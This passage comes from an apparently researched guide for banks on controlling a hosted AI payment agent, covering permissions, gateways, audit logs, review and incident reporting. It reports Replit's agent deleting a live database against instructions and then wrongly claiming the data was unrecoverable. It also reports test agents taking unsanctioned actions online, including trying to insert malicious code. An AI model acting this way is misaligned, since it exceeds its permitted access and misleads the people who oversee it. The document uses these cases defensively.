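Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported, in September, that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number of victims is probably much higher, since CyberScoop reports data theft from hundreds of organisations.

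Salesforce accepted the tokens as it was supposed to, so the intruder didn't need to exploit a flaw in it. The intruder exported records in bulk and searched them for more credentials, including passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues think finding these credentials was the main purpose of the thefts. A client could therefore lose control of a system it had never connected to Drift if an employee had once typed its password into a support case.

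On 20 August Salesloft asked clients to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) it didn't tell them that tokens had been stolen. An administrator could have taken the notice for routine maintenance. Salesloft also said at first, wrongly, that only clients who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. It replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but clients that had given Drift long-lived keys had to cancel them with each of the other software companies.

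A bank can prepare for a breach at its agent provider by listing every credential it has given the provider and where to cancel each one. It shouldn't expect a full explanation in the first weeks. In early September, Salesloft still hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment.

The thefts went on for at least ten days, partly because copying data leaves the original in place, so nobody misses it. A bank would probably notice stolen money sooner, but a thief could also use the payment agent's credential only to read payment histories. That might go unnoticed for as long as the thefts from Drift's clients did.

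### When an authorised agent does the damage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI coding agent that Replit ran on its own platform. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Most of the details come from Lemkin's public posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised. He said the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

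The agent could delete the live database without a stolen credential because it already had access. The only safeguard was an instruction not to delete it, which works only if the model follows it. Replit's separation of the databases is therefore the better protection.

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the same weakness in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In one case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The agents didn't have to break out of anything, because the testers had given them more access than they were supposed to use. A bank can make the same mistake when it sets up the payment agent's access.

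The Drift thefts involved stolen authority, while Replit's agent had excessive authority. Some protections work against only one of these.

| Protection | Against a thief | Against a faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire quickly | Yes | Hardly, since one bad command takes a second |
| Tokens tied to a private key | Yes, unless the thief controls the provider's software | No |
| Fewer permissions | Yes | Yes |
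| A daily total | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of irreversible steps | Yes, if the thief can't approve them too | Yes |

A bank that has focused only on protecting tokens may therefore have done little about the agent itself. Reducing permissions is usually the best first step because it limits what either a token thief or the agent can do. If Drift's tokens had given access to only the few records that a website chat needs, the intruder could have copied far less.

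### Permissions for the payment agent

The general rule, which security specialists call least privilege, is to give each user or program only the access its work requires. This is harder to apply to an agent because it chooses its own steps. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list this problem among their open questions.

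The payment agent does a narrow job, so the bank can use its test cases to work out most of the access the agent needs. It can check which records the agent needed for successful repairs, remove access to everything else and run the cases again. If the success rate falls, the bank can restore one permission at a time.

The result might look like this:

| Item | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The failed payment | Read it, but only for a case the bank has sent |
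| The account holder's earlier payments | Read those to the same payee over the past two years |
| Balances, other account holders and staff records | Nothing |
| Sanctions check | Read the result |
| Payee's account number | Correct it in the failed payment |
| Payee's name, amount, currency and paying account | Propose a correction for an employee to make |
| Release | Up to €10,000 per payment, within the daily total |
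| Limits, access rights, payment history and logs | Never change or delete anything |

The €10,000 limit doesn't cap the total the agent can send, because the payment system applies it to each payment separately. If a bad update made the agent send 2,000 payments of €10,000 to the wrong accounts, every one would pass the check, and the agent would misdirect €20 million. A thief can also take €1 million by sending 100 payments of €10,000.

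Even the €20 million figure holds only if the agent can release no payments other than the 2,000 that failed. If its credential lets it release any payment in the system, or create new ones, the total has no fixed limit. The payment system should therefore reject any release that doesn't match a case the bank sent to the agent, and allow only one release per case.

The bank also needs a daily limit, such as €7 million, which would leave room for the €6 million of an average day. A limit written into each task's token can't enforce this, because a token contains no record of the others. The payment system has to keep a running total for the agent across all its credentials. Otherwise the count might restart whenever the agent gets a new token.

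A program can use up €7 million in minutes, so the bank might add an hourly limit of €1.5 million, about twice the normal rate. If somebody noticed a fault within an hour, the agent would have released at most €1.5 million, or €3 million if the fault spanned two clock hours.

On some days, such as the end of a quarter, the limits will hold up legitimate payments. If the agent had €9 million of payments to release, €2 million, or about 670 payments of average size, would have to wait. Ten employees could check them in a little over two hours, at two minutes per payment. The bank should plan for this, because a manager with a long queue and no spare staff will probably raise the limit.

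Limits on amounts still leave a lot of money exposed, so the bank should also require an employee's approval whenever the account holder has not previously paid that supplier at the corrected account number. A thief with the agent's credential would then gain little unless an accomplice was already among the account holder's payees. This rule probably prevents more theft than a lower daily limit would. The agent must not be able to edit the bank's payment history, because the rule relies on it.

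Approval is most useful for steps that nobody can reverse. The bank can undo a wrong account number if the payment is still in its system and it has kept the old number. Once the money has reached another bank, recovering it may depend on the person who received it. The bank could also hold every released payment for 30 minutes so that staff could still stop it. If payments were released at an even pace, about 125 of them, worth €375,000 in total, would be waiting at any time. But the payments are already late, and some account holders would object to waiting another half hour.

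Asking staff for too many approvals makes each one less useful. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until he approves one without thinking. Constant requests from an agent can lead staff to approve them the same way. If 6% of the payment agent's cases involve an unfamiliar account number, an employee has 120 cases to approve each day. At two minutes each, that takes four hours, which one person can do carefully. The approval screen should show the old and new numbers and the payee's name directly from the bank's records, because the agent's summary could repeat the agent's mistake.

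Agents can also ask people for information, and an employee might reply with a password. The bank can prevent this by limiting the payment agent to fixed questions, such as whether a supplier has changed banks.

### Who keeps the credentials

If the agent provider stores the credential for the payment system, anyone who breaks into the provider's systems may be able to use that credential, even if a vault keeps it away from the agent.

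The alternative is a gateway, a program run by the bank that sits between the provider and the bank's systems. The provider's software sends each call to the gateway with a credential that works only there. The gateway checks the operation, the case number and the running totals. If the gateway allows the call, it adds the payment system's credential and passes the call on. It can also strip the reply of information the agent doesn't need, such as the account holder's balance.

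In the comparison below, the cost and delay are invented.

| | Credentials stored by the provider | Gateway run by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief at the provider gets | A credential for the payment system | A credential for the gateway, subject to its checks |
| Where the limits apply | In the payment system, if it supports them | In the gateway, on every call |
| How the bank stops the agent | It cancels each credential in each system | It closes the gateway to the agent |
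| Added delay | None | 0.05 seconds a call, or 0.75 seconds a case |
| Added cost | Little | €300,000 a year |
| Added risk of an outage | None | The agent stops if the gateway fails |

The delay hardly matters for a payment that has already failed, but the cost matters more. The bank repairs 500,000 payments a year (2,000 on each of 250 business days), and the gateway adds €0.60 to the cost of each. For a small bank with 100 cases a day, the same gateway would add €12 per repair. If an employee costs €36 an hour and needs ten minutes for a repair, the small bank could do each one by hand for €6. It would be better off using the limits already built into its payment software, or having the agent only propose repairs. It could also rent a gateway, but then it would have another provider to supervise.

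A gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it, so the payment system must refuse calls from the agent that arrive by any other route. The bank can easily set this up on systems it runs itself, but on a service hosted by another company, it can use only the settings that company offers. A Drift client would have gained little from a gateway if Salesforce had still accepted the client's tokens from anywhere.

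The gateway also can't check whether a permitted repair is sensible. If the furniture maker has used two account numbers for the same supplier and the agent chooses the wrong one, the call still passes every check. To find such mistakes, the bank has to review the agent's work and match its own logs to the provider's run records.

### What regulators and standards bodies offer

OSFI's July 2026 bulletin recommends much of this, including a unique identity for each agent, narrow permissions, and short-lived credentials that grant access only when needed. It also mentions lists of permitted tools, gateways, approval checkpoints for high-impact actions, and regular reviews of whether an agent still needs its access. The measures are voluntary, and OSFI doesn't suggest how long a credential should last or how large a daily total should be, so each bank has to decide.

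The OAuth standard is well established, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, relies on it. Booth and colleagues also consider SPIFFE, which gives running programs an identity they can prove, and SCIM, which could create and remove agents' identities across many systems. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The newer standards are less settled. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the infrastructure agents need is still maturing.

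NIST's work on agent identity may not answer a bank's main questions about hosted agents soon. The February draft, which drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), concentrates on agents that a firm can see and control closely, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The payment agent falls somewhere between the two, since the bank has a contract with the provider but doesn't control its computers. NCCoE is still seeking feedback on whether to build a demonstration, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

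A bank can test its own limits before these standards are ready. A supervisor can ask it to use the agent's credential in the test copy and try to release €10,001, read an unrelated account holder's payments and release the same payment twice. The payment system should refuse all three, even if the model has instructions never to try them.

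## Recording and reviewing what the agent does

Somebody has to review what the agent did, because access limits can't ensure that a permitted repair is the right one. The bank's system logs show what changed, and the agent provider's run record shows what the agent was told and what it tried.

Neither the bank's logs nor the run record is enough alone. In the furniture maker's case, the bank's logs prove that someone using the agent's credential replaced the account number at 10:42. They would look the same if the agent had followed its instructions, if text hidden in the payment had misled it, or if a thief had used the credential. The run record can help distinguish these explanations, but it covers only what the provider's software sent and received. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that an agent's report of success is not evidence that the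 intended effect happened exactly once. The agent could report one repair when the bank had released the payment twice.

The bank is in the weakest position when the provider controls the only record. This can happen if the agent works in a system that the provider also hosts, or if the bank's software saves only the final state of each payment. Suppose the €4,200 goes to a stranger, and the bank and the provider disagree about who should bear the loss. The provider could delete the step in which the agent ignored a mismatched name, and the bank would have no record of its own to check against. Most providers wouldn't do this, but an honest provider can still overlook things, as Anthropic did when its first search of its own test runs missed an incident. OSFI suggests that banks log and review agents' activity themselves and feed AI records into their existing security monitoring.

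### What the run record should contain

To join the two records, the bank needs an identifier that appears in both. It can create a case number when it sends out a failed payment, and require the provider's software to attach that number and a call number to every call. The payment system logs both numbers. Without them, the bank would have to match calls by time, which is unreliable when about one call arrives every second.

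This invented entry covers the call that corrected the furniture maker's payment:

| Field | Provider's run record | Bank's system log |
|---|---|---|
| Case and call | R-48213, call 13 | R-48213, call 13 |
| Agent | Payment repair agent | Payment repair agent |
| Person represented | Head of payment operations | Head of payment operations |
| Model | Name and exact version | Not available |
| Instructions | Standing instruction, version 7 | Not available |
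| Operation | Correct the payee's account number | Correct the payee's account number |
| Input | New number ending 4417, found in call 6 | Old number ending 4471, new number ending 4417 |
| Result | Payment system accepted the change | Number changed |
| Approval | None needed | None needed; payee already paid at this number |
| Time | Sent 10:42:07, answered 10:42:08 | 10:42:07 |

The record can give a version number for the instructions if the provider keeps the full text of every version. It should include the complete reply to each call, so that a reviewer can open call 6 and check whether the number was there. An approval should identify the call it applies to, because a general note that an employee approved the case wouldn't show whether she had seen the new account number. In Claude Managed Agents, the approval event contains "allow" or "deny" and the identifier of the tool call,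 according to Anthropic.

Providers can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents a task as a trace, made up of one span for each step. Each span has a start time, an end time and the identifier of the step that led to it. The standard's conventions for generative AI give common names to details such as the model, the tool and the tool's inputs.

A record can follow this format and still omit information the bank needs. Microsoft's *Agent observability* documents a preview service built on OpenTelemetry. Its sample tool call includes the tool's name and inputs but no result, and its sample model call gives the model's name without a dated version. An identifier for linking related records is optional. A contract should therefore specify the required fields as well as the standard.

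### Matching 30,000 calls a day

A program can compare the two records every day. In the illustration, 99.8% of the 30,000 calls match, which leaves 60 that don't. The percentage would be the same whether those 60 mismatches came from brief network faults in 60 different cases or from four whole cases of 15 calls each for which the provider has no record.

The bank might sort them like this:

| Type | Calls | How the bank recognises it | What the bank does |
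|---|---|---|---|
| Late entry | 41 | The missing record arrives before a set deadline | Nothing, unless the number grows |
| Lost reply | 16 | The provider recorded a call but no answer | Checks whether the payment system acted, and how many times |
| No recorded instruction | 3 | The bank logged a call that the provider has no record of | Stops the agent |

If the bank downloads records carelessly, it can mistake late entries for missing ones. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* warns that when clients collect Anthropic's activity records in fixed time windows, an entry that becomes available after its window has been collected won't appear in a later one. Clients can overlap the windows or search old ones again, and then remove duplicates. The export has no total count, so a client can't confirm from it alone that it has every entry. For the payment agent, the bank's own log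 provides the count.

Lost replies are riskier because the payment system may already have acted. Suppose it releases the €4,200 and the connection fails before it can confirm. If the provider's software then retries the payment, the timber supplier could receive €8,400.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with scripted requests and simulated suppliers, without an AI model. When the software lost the reply to a completed action and retried with a second supplier, it duplicated the action in all 50 variations. Retrying with the original supplier also duplicated the action in all 50 if that supplier couldn't recognise a repeated request. The tests show how the mechanism fails but don't measure how often it fails in practice.

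The solution is to keep the same identifier on every retry and have the receiving system perform each operation at most once. The provider's software should assign the identifier, because a model could request the same release under a new identifier and cause a second payment. In the illustration, the payment system allows only one release per case, so the 16 lost replies require about half an hour of checking but no shutdown.

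The three calls with no recorded instruction may mean that somebody else is using the credential, that the agent acted outside its task, or that the provider's records are incomplete. The bank can't safely leave the agent running while it finds out which, so it should stop the agent if even one such call remains unexplained after the deadline for late entries. This includes calls that only read data, since the Drift thieves copied data and changed nothing.

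Without the agent, the bank's staff can repair less than a quarter of the day's payments. If false alarms stopped it every week, managers would start to ignore the alarms. The bank can set the deadline for records by measuring how long they normally take to arrive. If nearly all of them arrive within ten minutes, an hour is generous. The bank should compare releases every hour, because the agent can release €1.5 million in that time, and leave the other calls until the evening.

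### What the large providers export

An hourly comparison works only if the provider delivers its records quickly. The main products differed widely in late 2026:

| Product | Records the client can get | Delay | How long they last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Events from each agent session, including tool calls and approvals | Available during the session | Until the client deletes them |
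| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Administrative events and events such as the creation of a chat | Up to 1 minute | 6 years |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, through Purview | Changes to agents and users' interactions with them, without the text | 30 minutes to 24 hours | 180 days by default; up to 10 years with extra licences |
| OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform | Conversations, sign-ins, and activity of custom agents and the Codex coding tool | Minutes | At least one connector can fetch only the last 30 days |

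The figure for Microsoft's delay comes from the company's training material for its Purview audit service. If an entry can take 24 hours to appear, the bank can't treat a call made on Monday morning as unexplained until Tuesday morning. By then the agent could have used up Monday's whole €7 million limit.

Anthropic's Activity Feed is the longest-lasting record, at six years, but it may not be the most useful because it leaves out the prompts and replies of programs that use the model through an API key. Anthropic's *Compliance API* lists Claude Code and Cowork, but not Managed Agents, among the products whose full session transcripts clients can retrieve through the same interface, so a bank would have to collect Managed Agents sessions separately. Apart from one type of event, the feed records activity only after the client switches it on, and it can't recover earlier activity.

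Copilot Studio's audit entries contain an identifier for the conversation, whose text is stored separately. According to Microsoft, the service also records when someone publishes an agent, edits one of its components or changes how it logs in. This could help a bank find unannounced changes, though the service's usage logs exclude some channels. A community guide to these controls adds that audit entries for Microsoft 365 Copilot name only the model's provider (*Control 1.7*). A reviewer could not tell from them which version of the model had answered.

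OpenAI's log files can't be altered once created, according to a December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The logs are available for only 30 days, according to Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, the documentation for a tool that copies them into a client's database. A bank using that tool would permanently lose entries if a broken connection went unnoticed for more than 30 days.

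All these exports go to the account holder. In the illustration, the agent provider holds the account with the model developer, so the bank gets the developer's records only if its contract requires the provider to pass them on.

### Keeping the records intact

The safest arrangement is for the provider's software to send each entry to the bank as the agent works, because the provider can't change a copy the bank already holds. Anthropic already supports something similar for Cowork and Claude Code, which can stream OpenTelemetry records to a system the client runs.

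If the provider sends only a digital fingerprint each evening, it has most of a day to rewrite a record unnoticed. Hourly fingerprints shorten that time and add almost no overhead. The provider can also chain the records by including in each one the fingerprint of the one before. If someone later changes record 500, every later fingerprint changes too, so the bank can detect the change using only the latest fingerprint.

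Comparing file sizes does not reliably show whether a file has changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a check of public web pages in which 294 of the 298 pages that changed kept the same length. Replacing one account number with another usually leaves the length the same too.

A fingerprint can't restore the original record, so the bank still needs a full copy. It can put the copy in write-once storage, where no one can alter a file before a set date. US securities rules accept either write-once storage or a system that keeps a complete trail of changes, according to *Control 1.7*. The bank's own logs need the same protection, because an employee who gave the agent too much access has as much reason to edit a log as the provider does.

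### How long to keep them

Storage is cheap enough that its cost shouldn't determine the retention period. If each call takes 20 kilobytes, a day's calls take 600 megabytes and five years of calls take 750 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

It is better to base the retention period on how long somebody might still question a payment. EU payment law gives account holders up to 13 months to report a payment that went wrong. Microsoft's audit service keeps records for 180 days by default, less than half that time. The bank can extend the period, but Microsoft's ten-year option doesn't cover records that already exist, so the bank has to choose it at the start. ASD, the Australian government's cyber security agency, recommends keeping certain logs for at least seven years.

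The EU's AI Act will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. The system's supplier and the firm using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is between 181 and 184 days, so a default retention period of 180 days would be too short.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as judging a person's creditworthiness, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. Payment repair isn't on the list, so the duties probably won't apply to the payment agent, though they would apply to an agent that decides people's loan applications.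 Even for agents that are covered, the Act mostly describes what the logs must make possible rather than listing their fields, so a log could comply and still omit the agent's full instructions.

However, run records contain account holders' names and payment histories, and EU data protection law allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it. OSFI also lists logs as a place where AI systems can leak data. The bank can keep the full record, since it already holds most of the same data, and have the provider delete its copy 30 days after the bank confirms receipt. The bank can later delete the text as well and keep the case number, model version, operations and times for longer. The chain of fingerprints should include a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain.

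Some model developers offer zero retention, which means they don't store prompts or replies after answering. The bank can still have a run record, because the agent provider's software handles every prompt and reply and can save them.

The bank has to check which products the setting covers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes Managed Agents from zero retention unless the client hosts them itself, and the transcripts remain until the client deletes them. Anthropic also says that the retention period an enterprise client sets for its chats doesn't apply to Managed Agents. A bank that expected automatic deletion could accumulate years of account holders' data without noticing. A firm using Copilot Studio can make the opposite mistake by setting text retention to zero days. Its log will then show that a conversation took place but not what anyone asked.

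Some models also have a minimum retention period. According to its documentation, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its Fable and Mythos models unless it authorises an exception. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that regulated firms found models with this requirement difficult to use and that Anthropic was removing it. Since the two accounts differ, a bank should get written confirmation of the terms for the model it uses.

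### Choosing which cases to read

Matching records can show that the agent made a call, but someone has to read the case to check that it chose the right supplier. Reading all 2,000 cases a day at two minutes each would take 67 hours. Suppose that each day the agent sends one payment to the wrong account, and one employee has two hours for review, enough for 60 cases. The detection rates in the table are invented.

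| Method | What the employee reads | Chance of finding the day's error | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 of the 2,000 cases | 3% | Most rare errors |
| Risk-based sample | 60 of the 100 riskiest cases | 48%, if those 100 contain 80% of errors | Errors of a kind nobody expected |
| Automated review | About 41 cases that a second AI model flags | 90%, if the model flags 90% of errors and 2% of sound cases | Errors that both models make |

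For the risk-based sample, the bank could choose cases in which the agent found two possible account numbers, made far more than 15 calls or repaired a payment to a new country. This finds more errors per hour of review than random selection, but the bank needs the random sample to estimate how often the agent goes wrong overall. If the bank reviews 20 random cases a day, or 420 a month, a month without a harmful error would suggest an error rate below about 0.7%. That could still mean up to 14 wrong payments a day, so the random sample is mainly useful for finding large problems that the bank's risk criteria missed.

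The figures for automated review are the least certain. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report both how many faults a tool catches and how often it raises false alarms, because a tool could catch every fault by flagging every case. In the example, only about one flag in 45 would mark a real error, and the employee might stop reading carefully after the first 30. Text that misled the agent could also mislead the reviewing model, especially if the two models are from the same family. The bank can measure the tool's catch rate and false-alarm rate by planting known errors among the cases.

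The employee could sensibly split the two hours between 20 random cases and 40 risky ones, with extra time for the automated flags. If the bank can't spare that time, it should use simple programs for whatever they can handle and have the employee review only the cases that need judgement.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Some agents explain their actions in writing, such as "I used the account number from the payment of 12 March." A reviewer can use this as a lead, but not as proof of why the agent acted. A language model writes an explanation in much the same way as any other text, so the explanation may be plausible without reflecting what determined the model's choice. Agents can also be wrong about the effects of their actions. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data it had deleted.

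The reviewer can first check the run record. If it shows that the agent never opened the March payment, the explanation is false. If the agent did open the payment, the bank can remove it from the test copy and run the case several times. If the agent keeps choosing the same number, the March payment probably wasn't the reason.

The test has to use the version that made the decision. Han shows why with a conventional credit model that refused an applicant whose risk score was 0.558, just above the cut-off of 0.55. Han changed the factors behind three stated reasons one at a time, and each change brought the score below the cut-off, as expected from the explanation. An updated model gave the same applicant 0.549 and would have referred the case to a person, so an explanation from that model couldn't account for the original refusal.

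### Evidence bundles

Han therefore proposes that firms keep an evidence bundle with everything they need to rerun a past decision. It would contain the model itself, the exact data sent to and from each tool, the randomness settings, the messages between agents, and the limits in force at the time.

For a hosted agent, the bank can get most of this. It already has the limits and the data its own systems returned, and the provider can supply the instructions and any messages between agents. But the developer of a closed commercial model is very unlikely to hand over the model, because that is the product it sells. The bank may also be unable to make the model's random choices repeatable. Han notes that Anthropic's interface never offered the setting for this.

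Han distinguishes explaining a decision from reproducing it. A bank can improve its explanations by keeping better records, whether or not the model developer cooperates, but it can't reproduce a decision after the developer has withdrawn the model. Even when a rerun gives the same decision, that doesn't prove the agents reached it in the same way. When Han repeated 32 cases with a chain of ten agents at default settings, the recorded steps differed in all of them, but the decision changed in only 25.

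The bank can still test a disputed payment while the old version is available. When it learns that a version will shut down in 60 days, it should test that version's open disputes first and save the results with the original run records.

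## Responding to an incident and deciding who is responsible

Suppose that at 06:00 on Tuesday 9 February 2027, the agent provider moves the illustrative payment agent to a new model version without telling the bank. The old version took a supplier's account number from the account holder's latest payment to that supplier. The new one sometimes takes an older number, which belongs to the supplier's former owner or to a finance company that used to collect its invoices. The account holder has paid into that account before, so the bank's check for unfamiliar numbers doesn't stop the payment. By evening the agent has sent 150 of its 2,000 payments to the wrong accounts. The 150 payments average €8,000 and total €1.2 million.

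The bank finds out at 07:00 on Wednesday, when an employee sees that 22 of the 300 answers in the overnight test have changed.

### The order of work

| Wednesday | Step | Does the bank need the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 07:10 | Stop the agent | No |
| 07:20 | Cancel its credentials | No |
| 07:30 | Preserve both sets of records | Yes, for the run records |
| 08:00 | Find every affected payment | Not at first |
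| 09:00 | Ask the receiving banks to return the money | No |
| 10:00 | Decide whether the incident is major | No |
| 11:00 | Inform the account holders | No |
| 13:00 | Send the supervisor the first report | No |
| Following weeks | Establish the cause and restart the agent | Yes |

The bank should stop the agent before it knows why the answers changed, since a false alarm means only a slow day, with staff repairing some payments by hand. It refuses the agent's calls first because that works at once. Then it cancels the credentials, including any refresh tokens, in case somebody has copied them.

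If the bank had stopped the agent at midday, it would have been left with half-finished cases. Staff can safely repeat a payment only if they know the first attempt failed. Waghmare and Sufi shut down their test software partway through a task and restarted it with a different supplier first in line. All 60 restarts eventually reported success, but 25 had performed the action more than once. The tests deliberately included weak setups, so real systems may do better. But an employee who takes over the agent's queue is in the same position as the replacement supplier, so she should check each open case in the payment system before releasing anything.

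The provider's engineers will probably want to switch back to the old model version quickly. They should first save the model version, instructions, tools and routing settings in use on Tuesday, because the bank will need them to establish the cause. The bank should also tell the provider in writing to suspend any automatic deletion of run records.

To find the wrong payments, the bank can compare each account number the agent entered on Tuesday with the one in the account holder's previous payment to the same supplier. If 190 differ, ten employees can check them in about 40 minutes, at two minutes each, and clear the 40 that were correct. This comparison finds only the kind of error the bank already knows about. Reading the other 1,810 payments would take the same ten people six hours, and they also have Wednesday's failed payments to repair. The run records could shorten that reading by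 showing which payments involved more than one possible account number.

Recovering the money is urgent because the recipients can spend it. Under the rules of the euro credit transfer scheme, the sending bank has ten business days to request the return of a payment sent because of a technical problem. The receiving bank may need its client's consent to return the money. A finance company will probably agree, but a former owner who has already spent the money may not.

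The bank should tell the 150 account holders what happened, when they will get their money back and whether it will pay the supplier for them. If it leaves out the last point, the furniture maker and the bank may both pay the timber supplier again.

The bank needs to know the cause and test the fix before restarting the agent. It could also run every account number the agent changes through the payee name check that EU banks already offer account holders. It shouldn't reconnect merely because the provider asks. Salesloft asked Drift's clients to reconnect before telling them about the stolen tokens.

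### Whether the incident is reportable

DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. It applies the same reporting rules to payment-related incidents at banks, whether or not technology caused them, and harm to the integrity of payment data is enough to qualify. The agent's wrong account numbers meet that test, even if the provider argues that nothing compromised security because the agent used a valid credential and stayed within its permissions.

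The bank then has to decide whether the incident is major. Under the EU rules in *Major Incidents and Materiality Thresholds*, it must have affected critical services and met either one particular threshold or at least two of the others. The first condition covers systems that support a critical or important function (Springlex, *Article 6 Criticality of services affected*, 2024), and the payment system supports one.

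The threshold covers malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses. If a thief used the agent's credential, the incident could therefore count as major even without any measurable loss. The European Union explains that such intrusions may have serious consequences even when their effects aren't immediately known.

An incident caused by a model's mistake has to meet two of the other thresholds to count as major. One is a cost of more than €100,000, which the bank will exceed if it refunds €1.2 million. Another is a duration of more than 24 hours. The first wrong payment left shortly after 09:00 on Tuesday, and the bank still hasn't resolved the incident by 10:00 on Wednesday, so it classifies the incident as major then.

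The rules also treat recurring smaller incidents as one major incident if they jointly meet the conditions. If the agent misdirected five payments in March and six in May for the same reason, the bank would have to consider them together.

### Reporting deadlines

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's three deadlines. The table applies these deadlines and the rules of four other jurisdictions to the illustration, as if the bank were subject to all of them and had determined at 10:00 on Wednesday that the incident was reportable.

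| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| EU, initial notification | 4 hours from classification as major, and no more than 24 hours from awareness | Wednesday, 14:00 |
| EU, intermediate report | 72 hours from sending the initial notification | Saturday, 13:00 |
| EU, final report | One month from the latest intermediate report | Monday 15 March, noon |
| US, bank to its federal regulator | 36 hours from determining that a notifiable incident has occurred | Thursday, 22:00 |
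| US, service provider to the bank | As soon as possible after determining that a notifiable incident has occurred | No fixed hour |
| New York | 72 hours from determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred | Saturday, 10:00 |
| UK | Immediately | No fixed hour |
| Singapore | 1 hour from discovery; cause and impact within 14 days | Wednesday, 11:00; 24 February |

The EU's intermediate report is due on a Saturday, and the bank can't wait until Monday to send it. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller firms may send the first two reports by noon on the next working day, but banks get this extension only for the final report. The final report is due one month after Saturday 13 February, which is Saturday 13 March, so the bank has until noon on Monday 15 March.

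If the bank doesn't classify the incident as major within the first 24 hours, it has four hours to report it once it does. This could tempt a bank to delay classification, so a supervisor should compare when the bank classified the incident with when it had the facts. A bank that can't meet a deadline must say so and explain why before it passes.

The bank can write the initial notification without the provider's help. It has to describe the incident, how it discovered it, which thresholds the incident met and which EU countries were affected, but it needs to give the incident's origin only if known. The final report must include losses, recoveries and root causes, and the bank will have trouble completing it if the provider refuses to say which model version ran on Tuesday.

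Some of the other rules are harder to apply to an authorised agent's mistake. US banks must report harm to systems or information that materially disrupts or degrades their operations, or is reasonably likely to. A large bank could reasonably conclude that 150 payments don't meet that test. Bank service providers must notify affected banks when an incident disrupts or degrades their service for four hours or more. The payment agent worked all day without interruption, so its provider might think it had nothing to report.

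New York's rule is based on attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, or to disrupt or misuse them, so it may not cover a mistake by an agent using its own credential. Singapore's rule covers system malfunctions as well as security incidents, but only if they have a severe and widespread impact or materially affect the bank's service. The UK regulators consulted on standard incident reports in December 2024, so a UK bank should check whether the new requirements apply yet.

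An EU bank may also have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours, since the payments may have disclosed the account holders' names and invoice details to strangers. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed single entry point through which firms would file reports under several EU laws, including DORA. Until the proposal becomes law, the bank needs a list of the reports it must file and who must receive each one.

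### When the notice clause covers only security breaches

A contract might require the provider to notify the bank "within 24 hours of a security breach, meaning unauthorised access to the bank's data". This invented clause doesn't apply to the incident, because nobody gained unauthorised access and the agent acted within its permissions when it changed and released the payments. Even if the provider noticed the problem at noon on Tuesday, the clause wouldn't require it to tell the bank.

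A better clause would define reportable events by their effect. It could require the provider to notify the bank when the agent acts contrary to its instructions, when the provider learns of an error that may affect the bank's cases, or when the agent runs on a version the bank hasn't approved. It should also cover problems that appear first at another client. If the provider learns on Tuesday morning that the new version is choosing old account numbers at a different bank, an early call could prevent most of the 150 wrong payments.

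The provider may worry about having to report every small mistake. The parties can agree on a threshold for reporting, such as three similar errors in a day, and the provider can send single errors in a weekly list.

### How often providers cause major incidents

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisors, counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025 in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Failures at third parties caused 29% of them. Firms classed 10% as cybersecurity incidents and 18% as payment-related. Human error contributed to 12%.

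The 29% includes failures at other financial firms and at infrastructure providers, and when one provider's failure disrupts 30 banks, each files its own report, so the figure doesn't measure how often technology providers fail. The count also leaves out about 15% of notified incidents, because their final reports hadn't arrived by early February 2026. The supervisors suspect that firms under-reported payment-related incidents by not ticking every category that applied.

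The figures also don't show how many incidents involved AI agents. Firms choose root causes from five broad categories, and the illustrative bank could plausibly choose "system failure", "process failure" or "external event". Two banks with the same faulty agent could therefore report different root causes.

Firms reported recovering money in only about 3% of the incidents. Many incidents caused little loss to recover, and about a third of the recovery entries were unusable, partly because some firms had typed dates instead of amounts. Even so, a bank shouldn't plan on recovering its losses from somebody else.

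### Three separate questions

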